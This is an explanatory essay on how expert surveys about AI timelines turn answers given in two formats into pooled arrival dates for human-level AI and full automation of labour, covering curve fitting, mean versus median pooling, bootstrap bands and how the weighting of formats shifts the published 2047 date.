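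In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave their dates, assuming this would happen.

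The median expert gave a probability of 80%, with a 25% date of 2039, a 50% date of 2050 and a 75% date of 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave 80% and had a median 50% date of 2047.

Asking in two parts deals with "never" better than a tick box does, because someone who doubts that AGI will arrive this century can say so and still give sensible dates. But the result is easy to misread, because the 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does turns the three dates into a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% in about 2057, though this is a rough figure because the median probability and the median dates need not come from the same people. Comparing 2050 with an ordinary 50% date from another survey would therefore introduce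 a discrepancy of about seven years, separate from any effect of format or averaging.

### Comparing pooled forecasts across formats

Once outcomes are known, a panel that collects both probabilities and quantiles needs a separate scoring rule for each. Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for probabilities and, for quantiles, a score that depends on how far each quantile falls from the true value and on which side. A Brier score of 0.2 can't be compared directly with an error measured in dollars or years.

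Han and Budescu (2019), in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators*, propose a way around this called the quantile metric. They score each individual and the pooled forecast by the same rule, chosen to suit the format. The metric is the share of individuals whom the pooled forecast equals or beats. A pooled forecast that does at least as well as 48 of 60 people is at the 80th percentile, whatever the units of the original score.

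They tried it on the accounting students' 2007 stock forecasts, using the 60 students with complete answers, and pooled each kind of answer by its mean and by its median. The table gives the percentile of the pooled forecast from all 60 students. The intervals are scored by a rule that penalises both their width and how far they miss the true price.

| Students' answers | Pooled by the mean | Pooled by the median |
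|---|---|---|
| Probability of a price above $20 | 77th | 90th |
| 50% interval | 68th | 83rd |
| 70% interval | 83rd | 85th |
| 90% interval | 93rd | 93rd |

The first column compares the two convenient pairings. Taking the mean of the students' probabilities is probability averaging at a single price, and taking the mean of the ends of their intervals is quantile averaging. Pooling improved the probabilities more than the 50% intervals but less than the 70% and 90% intervals, so neither pairing is better throughout. Han and Budescu attribute part of the ranking among the intervals to the score, which penalises width less at higher confidence levels. The medians did at least as well as the means in every row, and they think this is because a few very poor forecasters pulled the means away from the truth.

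The metric ranks each pool only against the people who contributed to it, so it does not show which format produces better forecasts. If everyone gave terrible intervals and quite good probabilities, the pooled interval could reach a higher percentile than the pooled probability and still be the worse forecast.

The width-and-miss score would also be hard to apply to AI dates, because it requires the actual year of arrival. That year is known only for milestones that AI has already reached, and scoring only those favours forecasts of early dates.

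## How did the AI surveys turn answers in both formats into one date?

ESPAI publishes a single 50% date for each milestone, although half of its respondents answer with probabilities and the other half with years. To combine them, Grace and colleagues fit a full probability curve to each person's answers, then average the curves' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the choice of curve made almost no difference to the pooled forecast. Taking the median instead of the mean changed it a good deal, though least around the 50% date.

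### From three answers to a curve

Cleaning removed at most 1,356 of the 17,793 answers about milestones in the 2023 survey, or under 8%. Each remaining answer consists of three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. If someone in the fixed-probabilities group answered 5, 20 and 50 years, their points are (5, 10%), (20, 50%) and (50, 90%). If someone in the fixed-years group gave HLMI chances of 10%, 30% and 50%, their points are (10, 10%), (20, 30%) and (40, 50%). The remaining steps treat the points the same way whether the survey supplied the years or the probabilities.

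The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx.$$

Here $t$ is the number of years after the survey, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis, and $k$ sets its shape. When $k = 1$, the curve is exponential and the yearly chance of the event stays the same. With a larger $k$, the event is unlikely at first and becomes more likely as the years pass.

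For each respondent, the computer looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that make the curve miss the three points by as little as possible, measured by the squared differences in probability:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j - F(t_j)\bigr)^2.$$

A gamma curve closely fits the answers of the respondent who named 5, 20 and 50 years. With $k = 1.6$, it can reach 10% after about 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 51.

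Averaging the fixed-years group with the fixed-probabilities group requires a full curve for every respondent. Raw answers are also hard to compare across waves, because "within 20 years" meant by 2042 in the 2022 wave and by 2043 in the next one. Adamczewski thinks the raw answers might be preferable for reporting only one question in one format, because any curve adds assumptions that the respondent never saw.

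Some answers barely constrain the curve. At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. Any curve that stays at 0% for 50 years fits these answers perfectly, whether it reaches 50% after 100 years or after 10,000. The pooled 50% date for FAOL was 93 years away, so it depends partly on where the software put these curves.

### From the curves to a date

For HLMI in 2023, Grace and colleagues had 875 curves from the fixed-probabilities format and 837 from the fixed-years format. They pooled all the curves and took the mean probability at each year, weighting every respondent equally. The mean curve crosses 50% after about 24 years, which gives 2047.

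The surveys include answers of "never", counting them as 100 million years in 2023 and as the largest number any other respondent gave in 2022. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 results were insensitive to the number chosen, as one would expect from a mean of probabilities.

### The interval around the curve

The published graphs also show a 95% bootstrap confidence interval as a band around the pooled curve. A bootstrap imitates running the survey again by drawing 1,714 curves at random from the 1,714 in the data. Each curve is put back after it is drawn, so some respondents appear several times and others not at all, and the mean of the new set differs slightly from the original mean. Repeating this many times gives a range of means for each year, and the band covers the middle 95% of them.

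With so many respondents, the mean has little sampling error. Probabilities lie between 0 and 100%, so where their mean is 50%, their standard deviation is at most 50 points. The standard error of the mean is then at most $50/\sqrt{1714}$, or 1.2 points, and the band extends at most 2.4 points to each side. The HLMI curve rises by nearly two points a year between 20% and 50%, so 2.4 points corresponds to a year or two. The FAOL sample is smaller and its curve much flatter, so the same calculation allows eight years or more on each side.

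The band describes the error from sampling these researchers and not others like them. It does not cover bias from people who systematically decline to answer. When Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. They found no sign of strong participation bias overall, but opinions vary between groups. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. The band is also calculated with the questions, gamma curves and pooling rule held fixed, so it can be a few years wide even when the two formats give dates 17 years apart.

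The band also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph. He thinks the ESPAI researchers understand this but casual readers may not. Grace and colleagues warn that the band is thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample grew, not because the forecasts converged. Adamczewski's own graph replaces the bootstrap band with one that covers the middle half of the individual curves, which is the change he is most confident about.

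### The dates from each wave

| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, whose text also gives 2136 as the FAOL date from the 2016 survey. The last row comes from Portfolio.

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027, after reaching 2029 in the 2022 survey. The pooled curve therefore became steeper. A reader who saw only the 50% dates could wrongly conclude that the whole forecast had moved earlier.

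The large fall after 2022 also appears without the gamma curves. Grace and colleagues compared the years that fixed-probabilities respondents entered for a 50% chance of HLMI, using trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest answers. The mean wait fell by 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4). The wider choice of venues in 2023 can't explain the fall either, because that year respondents from the two original conferences and those from the added venues differed by only about three months in their HLMI dates.

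Portfolio's 2059 for the 2022 wave is the unrevised date and is not evidence that the 2024 wave used a new method. The published paper prints 2060, but it also describes the forecast as 37 years away, which gives 2059 when counted from 2022.

AI Impacts describes the surveys as very similar to one another, but the method of analysis could still have changed. AI Impacts (2024) published Adamczewski's reanalysis in December 2024, the month it collected answers for the fourth wave. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later waves. That code lets the user choose the curve, the fitting rule and the pooling rule, and Portfolio's note on methods covers the sample but not these choices. Even a switch from mean to median would probably have moved the 50% date very little, because the two rules gave similar 50% dates for each milestone in the 2023 data.

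A change in who publishes may matter more. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from.

### Curves that miss the answers

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's three points but usually not all three. For example, a respondent might give a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 100 because she thinks HLMI will probably come soon, but may take a very long time if it doesn't.

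A gamma curve with $k = 4.5$ passes through her first two points but reaches 90% after about 18 years instead of 100. By year 100 it is practically at 100%, ten points too high. A gamma curve through her last two points would give about 40% by year 5, 30 points too high. The fitting rule squares the errors, so the second curve counts as nine times worse. The fitted curve is therefore very close to the first and leaves out the one-in-ten chance she gave to waiting more than a century.

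Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. The typical fit was acceptable, but in the worst 15% or so, the curve matched two points closely and missed the third badly. The missed point was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%, which raised the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1.

He blames the fitting rule as well as the gamma curve. Squared error treats a ten-point miss as equally serious at 50% and at 90%, although going from 90% to nearly 100% removes almost all doubt. He prefers the log loss:

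$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\Bigl[p_j\log F(t_j) + (1-p_j)\log\bigl(1-F(t_j)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This rule penalizes a fitted curve about 26 times as much for turning an answer of 90% into 99.98% as for turning an answer of 50% into 60%. The extreme points now influenced the fitted gamma curves.

He also replaced the gamma curve with what he calls flexible distributions, smooth curves that pass exactly through any number of points. He developed them himself, and their full mathematics is proprietary. Other researchers can check his results with the fitted curves he published, but they need a paid service to fit new ones.

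Using the log loss, the flexible curves, or two other families of curves (the Weibull and the generalised gamma) made little difference to the pooled curve. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were good enough, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

Part of the answer may be that squared error in probability suits a mean of probabilities, despite its faults for describing one person. If the curves of 15% of respondents were all ten points too high in some year, the pooled curve would be only 1.5 points too high. Errors can be larger between the points a respondent gave. For the imaginary respondent in year 20, the gamma curve gives about 95%, while a straight line between her answers gives 54%. But errors of that size would shift the mean by much only if many people had them in the same direction.

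### The median in place of the mean

Adamczewski compared mean and median pooling for HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations in the survey. In all six cases the median forecast is more concentrated than the mean forecast, giving later dates for small probabilities and earlier dates for large ones.

The early part of this pattern is already visible in the raw fixed-years answers.

| Chance within | Mean answer | Median answer |
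|---|---|---|
| *HLMI* | | |
| 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| *FAOL* | | |
| 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| 50 years | 25% | 10% |

Most respondents think full automation of labor within ten or twenty years is very unlikely, but a minority give it a high chance, which raises the mean without moving the median. The skew reverses for dates far in the future. Most respondents think full automation is nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable minority give it a low probability, which lowers the mean.

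In between, for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one large cluster of FAOL probabilities near zero and another near 100%. Suppose that 55 of 100 people are near zero and 45 are near 100%. The mean is about 45% and the median is near zero. If ten of the 55 give probabilities near 100% for a year a few decades later, the mean rises to about 55%, but the median jumps almost to 100%. This is why the median curve is steeper. The HLMI answers have the same skew in a milder form, without the two clusters.

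The steepness may not be an advantage. When 45% of researchers think something is almost certain by 2100, a pooled probability near zero leaves out a disagreement that readers would want to know about. A more concentrated pool also worsens any overconfidence in the individual forecasts. Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and calls the mean of probabilities a reasonable option. He chose the median only because it gives the same curve whether one pools years or probabilities.

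### Two averages that failed on these data

Averaging the years was impossible in practice, as the fixed-probabilities answers show.

| Years until a chance of | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 5 | 508,000 | 40 |
| 50% | 1,310 | 20 | 784,000 | 70 |
| 90% | 457,000 | 50 | 1,010,000 | 100 |

Four answers of "never" among 875 respondents are enough to produce a mean of 457,000 years. A single "never" at 50% would have added 114,000 years to the mean, so the HLMI mean of 1,310 years at that probability must come from people who typed very large numbers. Adamczewski considered the geometric mean of the years, which huge values affect less, but he ran into numerical and conceptual problems with it too.

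Another candidate was the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasters recommend for pooling probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% means odds of 1 to 9. To pool $n$ forecasts, one multiplies their odds, takes the $n$th root and converts the result to a probability.

The geometric mean of odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than the ordinary mean does. In Adamczewski's example, the ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This tenfold difference in one forecast should affect the average if the forecaster really can tell 1% from 0.1%, but it should have little effect, as with the ordinary mean, if she is merely overconfident.

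The method fails on the ESPAI data because many respondents answer exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the pooled probability is zero whatever the other respondents answer. A single 100% makes the pooled probability 100%, and if both answers are present, the result is undefined. Fitted curves cause the same problem when they come so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1. Very high probabilities round to 1 sooner than equally extreme low ones round to 0, because computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below 1.

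The usual fix is winsorizing, which replaces every value beyond some limit with the limit itself. But the choice of limit then determines the result, for example when combining two forecasts of 0% and 50%.

| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% |

At a limit of 10%, the result equals the ordinary mean. Adamczewski found roughly the same in the survey data, where the mean of probabilities behaves like a geometric mean of odds that treats answers below 10% as 10% and those above 90% as 90%. He thinks this shows extreme distrust of the answers, especially as the fixed-probabilities format asks people for their 10% and 90% years. This is a fair criticism of the mean, but it doesn't establish which limit would be better, and he doesn't use the method for his main result.

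### Merging the milestones and merging the formats

Adamczewski's recommended forecast also merges the answers on HLMI with those on FAOL, so pooling alone does not explain why his dates differ from the published ones.

| Pooled forecast for 2023 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, as published | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, as published | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, Adamczewski | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

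(His own table prints 2110 as the published 50% date for FAOL, but his text and the paper both give 2116.)

A rough calculation separates the effect of merging the milestones from the effect of replacing the mean with the median. Averaging the published HLMI and FAOL curves with equal weight merges the milestones but keeps the mean. If straight lines join the known points, this average reaches 20% in about 2037 and 50% in about 2080, so merging accounts for most of the move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. The average is only at about 65% in 2116, so it reaches 80% after that. Using the median moves the 20% date about a decade later, to 2048, and moves the 80% date up to 2103, before the 80% date for either milestone on its own.

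Adamczewski merges the milestones because he regards them as two ways of asking the same question, and because readers given two dates will mostly quote one of them. More people answered about HLMI, so he resamples the FAOL answers until both milestones count equally. He is moderately confident in this step. In a longer summary, he would also report the spread of opinion. Nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103, but in the curves fitted to respondents' answers, the middle half of the probabilities runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

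The published analysis keeps HLMI and FAOL separate but pools fixed-years and fixed-probabilities respondents. Some would object to merging HLMI and FAOL too, because the two milestones are too far apart and answers that depend so much on the wording don't express a single opinion. Adamczewski replies that pooling the formats already merges answers that depend on the wording. Anyone who rejects such merging on principle would have to separate the formats as well.

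One can reasonably merge the formats and still keep the milestones apart, though. Both formats ask about the same event under the same definition, so any difference between them must come from the way people answer, whereas HLMI and FAOL differ in their definitions and instructions. Still, his argument does show that merging the formats is a choice that needs its own defence. Grace and colleagues plot a separate HLMI curve for each format in an appendix, but the 2047 date comes from the merged curve.

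## How do the format and the averaging rule combine in the reported date?

The size and direction of the gap between the formats depend on how the analyst pools the answers. In the 2023 answers on HLMI, the fixed-years format doubles the time until the 50% date compared with the fixed-probabilities format, whether the analyst takes medians or averages the probabilities. Switching between those two rules moves the date by only three to six years. If the analyst averages the years instead, the fixed-probabilities format gives the later date, by more than twelve centuries.

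### Four dates from two forecasters

The early forecaster's 50% date is 10 years away and the late forecaster's is 50 years away. Their pooled 50% date is 30 years away under quantile averaging and 20.3 years away under probability averaging. Suppose they answered in the fixed-probabilities format, and that the fixed-years format would have made every date 1.5 times as far away (a figure invented for this example). Their 50% dates in the fixed-years format would then be 15 and 75 years away, and the pooled dates would be as follows.

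| Pooled 50% date, in years | Quantile averaging | Probability averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities format | 30 | 20.3 |
| Fixed-years format | 45 | 30.4 |

Suppose both teams survey the same two people. If each team takes the average that is convenient for its format, one reports 30 years and the other 30.4. They might conclude that the format doesn't matter, although it has moved every answer by half. If each takes the less convenient average, they report 20.3 and 45 years, which differ by more than a factor of two.

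The table has a simple structure because stretching everyone's curve by some factor stretches either average by the same factor. Let $T$ be the date from the fixed-probabilities format with probability averaging. Let $s$ be the factor by which the fixed-years format lengthens dates, and let $r$ be the quantile average's date divided by the probability average's date. The four dates are then

$$T, \qquad rT, \qquad sT, \qquad rsT.$$

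The convenient pairings give $rT$ and $sT$, so they agree when $s$ equals $r$. The crossed pairings give $T$ and $rsT$, so their ratio is $rs$, the product of the two effects. In the example, $s$ is 1.5 and $r$ is 1.48, so the convenient pairings nearly match.

### When the effects do not cancel

The values of $s$ and $r$ need not be equal, because $s$ depends on how people respond to a question, and $r$ depends on the shapes of their curves and how far apart the curves are. With a stretch of 2, which is closer to what ESPAI found for HLMI, the convenient pairings would give 30 and 40.6 years, and the crossed pairings would give 20.3 and 60 years.

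Probability averaging can also make the date later, as it did for the two bell curves in which the forecaster expecting a late date was the more confident one. Their pooled 50% date was 44 years after 2026 under quantile averaging and 56 years after under probability averaging. Stretching these by a factor of 1.5 for the fixed-years format gives 66 and 84 years. The convenient pairings then give 44 and 84 years, nearly a factor of two apart, because the format and the averaging rule shift the date in the same direction. The crossed pairings give 56 and 66 years.

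The format may also change how much people disagree. The next table shows three ways the fixed-years format might move the early and late forecasters from their original 10 and 50 years. In all three, their mean 50% date rises from 30 to 45 years.

| Their 50% dates under fixed years | Quantile averaging | Probability averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 60 | 45 | 41.7 |
| 15 and 75 | 45 | 30.4 |
| 10 and 80 | 45 | 24.1 |

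When analysts average years, changing the format moves the date from 30 to 45 in every row. The same change has an uneven effect when they average probabilities, more than doubling the date in the top row, from 20.3 to 41.7, but raising it by less than a fifth in the bottom row, because averaging probabilities makes the 50% date earlier by a larger amount when the forecasters are further apart.

In the bottom row, if each format is paired with its convenient averaging rule, the fixed-years survey would report 24.1 years and the fixed-probabilities survey 30, even though the fixed-years format didn't make anyone's date earlier. A reader comparing the two reports would get the direction of the format effect wrong.

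### The same exercise with the 2023 answers

The raw answers that Adamczewski published allow a similar comparison for real respondents. The table gives the number of years until each pooled probability, before any curve fitting. For the fixed-years format, straight lines join the pooled answers, starting from zero probability in 2023.

| | Fixed probabilities, median year | Fixed probabilities, mean year | Fixed years, median probability | Fixed years, mean probability |
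|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 5 | 41 | 10 | 5 |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 | 1,310 | 40 | 35 |
| FAOL, 10% | 40 | 508,000 | 50 | 16 |
| FAOL, 50% | 70 | 784,000 | after 50 | after 50 |

The mean probabilities for HLMI were 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6% at 10, 20 and 40 years, so a straight line between the last two reaches 50% at about 35 years. The median probability doesn't reach 50% until year 40. So the mean gives an earlier 50% date than the median in the fixed-years format, but a far later one in the fixed-probabilities format.

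The convenient averages are therefore far from cancelling the format gap here. The factor $r$ is enormous because a few respondents entered huge numbers of years, whereas in the two-forecaster example, averaging years instead of probabilities made the date about one and a half times as far away.

Medians avoid this problem, but the gap between the formats remains, at 20 years against 40. Median pooling gives the same curve in either direction only when both directions start from the same forecasts. The two halves of the ESPAI sample gave different forecasts, so changing the pooling direction cannot remove the gap.

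A survey team would more plausibly pair the median year with the mean probability, since both are easy to calculate and neither is at the mercy of one huge number. For a 50% chance of HLMI, this gives 20 and 35 years, a smaller gap than the medians show. For a 10% chance, both come out at about 5 years, even though the medians for the two formats differ by a factor of two. The cancellation in the invented example does therefore occur in real answers, but only at one point on the curve. (The 5 years for the mean probability rests on the line from zero to 18.3%, so it could easily be off by a year or two.)

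### What the fitted curves add

Averaging probabilities in the fixed-probabilities format requires fitted curves, which Grace and colleagues provide for HLMI. Their curve for each format is the mean of individual probabilities, so the two formats can be compared under this averaging rule, which the raw answers alone don't allow.

| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
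|---|---|---|
| Median of the raw answers | 20 | 40 |
| Mean of the fitted probabilities | 17 | 34 |

The two effects multiply almost exactly, as in the formula. Changing the format doubles the time to the reported date in both rows, and averaging probabilities shortens it by 15% in both columns. Round numbers in the answers must have helped make the pattern so regular.

A uniform stretch like the one in the invented example looks fairly realistic for HLMI. At the sceptical end, 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance of HLMI at least 20 years away, while 15% of the fixed-years group gave it a chance of 10% or less within 40 years, again double the time. The optimists' answers differed less, with the earliest 15% reaching an even chance within 7 years in one format and within 10 in the other. So the fixed-years format may spread answers out a little as well as making them later,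 although the difference between 7 and 10 is too small to be strong evidence when so many people choose 10.

For FAOL, the averaging rule can matter more than the format. The median 10% dates for the two formats are 40 and 50 years away, but in the fixed-years format the mean probability reaches 10% after only 16 years, because the minority who expect full automation soon raise the mean.

The 50% date for FAOL is much less secure. The mean fixed-years probability is only 24.7% at 50 years, the latest year the question asked about, so any 50% date for this group depends on extrapolation. Extending the straight line between the answers for 20 and 50 years gives a date about 112 years away. Assuming instead that the yearly chance of FAOL, given that it hasn't happened yet, stays at its average for that period gives 131 years. If the yearly chance keeps falling, as it often does when people disagree,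 the date is later still, and the probability may never reach 50%. These three assumptions fit the pooled answers equally well.

Grace and colleagues give separate dates by format for HLMI but not for FAOL. Their data and Adamczewski's code are open, so anyone can calculate the two FAOL dates. The fixed-years date would still depend heavily on the family of curves fitted, so the ratio between the two dates would reflect the fitting as much as the format.

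### Merging the two groups

The published date for HLMI comes from neither format alone, but from the mean of all the fitted curves, which AI Impacts calls the "aggregate forecast". If a share $w$ of respondents had the fixed-probabilities format, the merged curve is

$$F_M(t) = w\,F_P(t) + (1-w)\,F_Y(t),$$

where $F_P$ and $F_Y$ are the averaged curves of the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years groups.

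If the two-forecaster example were a large survey, with half the respondents to each format holding the early view and half the late one, probability averaging would give a 50% date of 20.3 years for one format and 30.4 years for the other. With equal shares for the two formats, the merged 50% date would be 24.8 years. Changing the shares could move it anywhere between 20.3 and 30.4 years.

| Share answering in the fixed-probabilities format | Merged 50% date, in years |
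|---|---|
| 0% | 30.4 |
| 25% | 27.5 |
| 50% | 24.8 |
| 75% | 22.4 |
| 100% | 20.3 |

The date moves even if nobody's opinion changes, because $F_P$ is higher than $F_Y$ in every year. Asking one more person in the fixed-probabilities format instead of the fixed-years format replaces a lower probability with a higher one, so the merged curve reaches 50% sooner.

A short approximation shows by how much. Write $\tau$ for the 50% date of the fixed-probabilities group, and suppose that the fixed-years curve is the same curve stretched by $s$. Near the middle, curves like these are close to straight lines when the years are on a logarithmic scale, with some slope $b$:

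$$F_P(t) \approx 0.5 + b\,\ln\frac{t}{\tau}, \qquad F_Y(t) \approx 0.5 + b\,\ln\frac{t}{s\tau}.$$

Putting both into the formula for the merged curve and setting it equal to 50% gives

$$t \approx \tau\, s^{\,1-w}.$$

With equal shares, the merged date is $\tau\sqrt{s}$, the geometric mean of the two groups' dates, which is always a little earlier than the midpoint. The formula reproduces every row of the table to one decimal place. For HLMI, with $\tau$ at 17 years and $s$ at 2, it gives 24.0 years, which matches the published date of 2047.

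The 2047 date therefore depends on how the two formats are weighted. Grace and colleagues didn't know which format is more accurate, so they combined the two "with equal weight". That is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the true date lies halfway between the two formats' results. An analyst who trusted the fixed-years format twice as much would set $w$ to one third and get about 2050, while one who trusted the fixed-probabilities format twice as much would get about 2044.

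The fixed-probabilities group had 875 people and the fixed-years group had 837. By the same formula, this imbalance makes the pooled date about two months earlier than an equal split would. Some imbalance is hard to avoid, because certain mistakes are possible in only one format. Grace and colleagues dropped 117 answers whose probabilities for the three years added up to 100%, and 95 that lacked a numeric year. These counts cover all the milestones and roughly offset each other. If a future wave lost many more people from one format than from the other, its pooled date could move even if opinions had not changed. At a 60 to 40 split, the HLMI date would move by about a year and a half.

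Median pooling doesn't remove this dependence. If someone's 50% date is 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other, and the pooled date lies between the two, changing the format moves that person to the other side of the median.

### The ends of the merged curve

At 50%, as at every other probability, the merged date lies between the dates from the two formats, but its relative position between them can vary with the probability. This is easiest to see when each group's curve is fairly narrow. Suppose the averaged curve for the fixed-probabilities group is a bell curve centred 20 years from now with a standard deviation of 5 years, and the curve for the fixed-years group is centred 40 years from now with a standard deviation of 10 years.

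| Years until | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities group | 13.6 | 20 | 26.4 |
| Fixed-years group | 27.2 | 40 | 52.8 |
| Merged, equal shares | 15.7 | 26.7 | 48.4 |

The merged curve reaches 10% after 15.7 years, when the fixed-probabilities group gives the event a chance of nearly 20% and the fixed-years group less than 1%. That 10% therefore comes almost entirely from the fixed-probabilities group. By the time the merged curve reaches 90%, in year 48.4, the fixed-probabilities group has been at practically 100% for more than a decade, so the merged curve can't reach 90% until the fixed-years group reaches 80%.

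The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let $\tau_P$ and $\tau_Y$ be the years in which the two groups reach some probability, and let $f_P$ and $f_Y$ be the average slopes of their curves between those years and the year $T$ in which the merged curve reaches it. Then

$$T = \frac{w f_P\,\tau_P + (1-w) f_Y\,\tau_Y}{w f_P + (1-w) f_Y}.$$

The weight on each group's date is proportional to the group's share and to the slope of its probability curve. The earlier curve is steeper at low probabilities but has flattened by high probabilities, where the later curve accounts for most of the rise.

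The drift is much weaker for wide, skewed curves such as those of the early and late forecasters. With equal shares and a stretch of 1.5, the merged 10% date lies 41% of the way from the earlier format's date to the later format's. The merged 90% date lies 48% of the way, and the merged date clearly favours the later format only at 99%, where it lies 60% of the way. The HLMI curves are also wide, so the published 10% date of 2027 probably leans only modestly towards the fixed-probabilities group. The 80% date of 2110 should lean more towards the fixed-years group. Half of the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 50 years.

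### The format gap as disagreement

As in any probability average, drawing a date from the merged curve starts with picking a respondent at random. Here that also picks the format, which AI Impacts had assigned by chance. The spread of the merged curve therefore includes the result of a coin toss about wording:

$$\text{Var}(M) = w\,\text{Var}(P) + (1-w)\,\text{Var}(Y) + w(1-w)(\mu_P-\mu_Y)^2.$$

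Here $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Y$ are the mean dates of the two groups. The last term has the same form as the disagreement term in any probability average, and the merged curve alone can't be used to tell them apart. But a difference between randomly assigned groups isn't a disagreement between experts in the usual sense.

How much this matters depends on what else is in the sum. For the two bell curves, the format gap supplies 100 of the total variance of 162.5, well over half. For the early and late forecasters with a stretch of 1.5, it supplies about 2%, because their own uncertainty and their real disagreement are so large. (The stretch also widens the fixed-years curves, so the last term doesn't capture everything that the format does to the spread.)

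The HLMI answers appear to be nearer the second case. The merged curve reaches 50% in 2047. Drawing straight lines between the raw means puts the fixed-years group at about 39% in that year, so the fixed-probabilities group must be at about 61%. This 22-point gap adds $11^2$, or 121, to the variance of individual probabilities. For a date four years earlier, the middle 70% of the fixed-years group ranged from 4% to 75%, which suggests a standard deviation of around 30 points and a variance of about 900. On these rough figures, the format accounts for about a tenth of the apparent disagreement.

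Adamczewski concedes that the range of opinion in his plot is wide partly because the answers are so sensitive to the wording of both the format and the milestone. The milestone probably contributes more. In 2047 the published HLMI curve is at 50% and the published FAOL curve is at about 17%, a gap of 33 points, so merging the milestones with equal weight would add roughly twice as much variance as merging the formats does. Most of the spread would remain even if everyone had answered the same question in the same format.

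An analyst could also merge the formats horizontally, by averaging probabilities within each group and then averaging the two groups' years. For HLMI this gives a 50% date of 25.5 years instead of 24. For the two bell curves, it gives a single bell curve centred on year 30 with a standard deviation of 7.5 years, compared with 12.7 for the vertical merger. As with individual forecasts, the horizontal version makes sense if the formats distort one underlying opinion in opposite directions, and the vertical version makes sense if one format measures it well and the other badly. The surveys haven't shown which is true.
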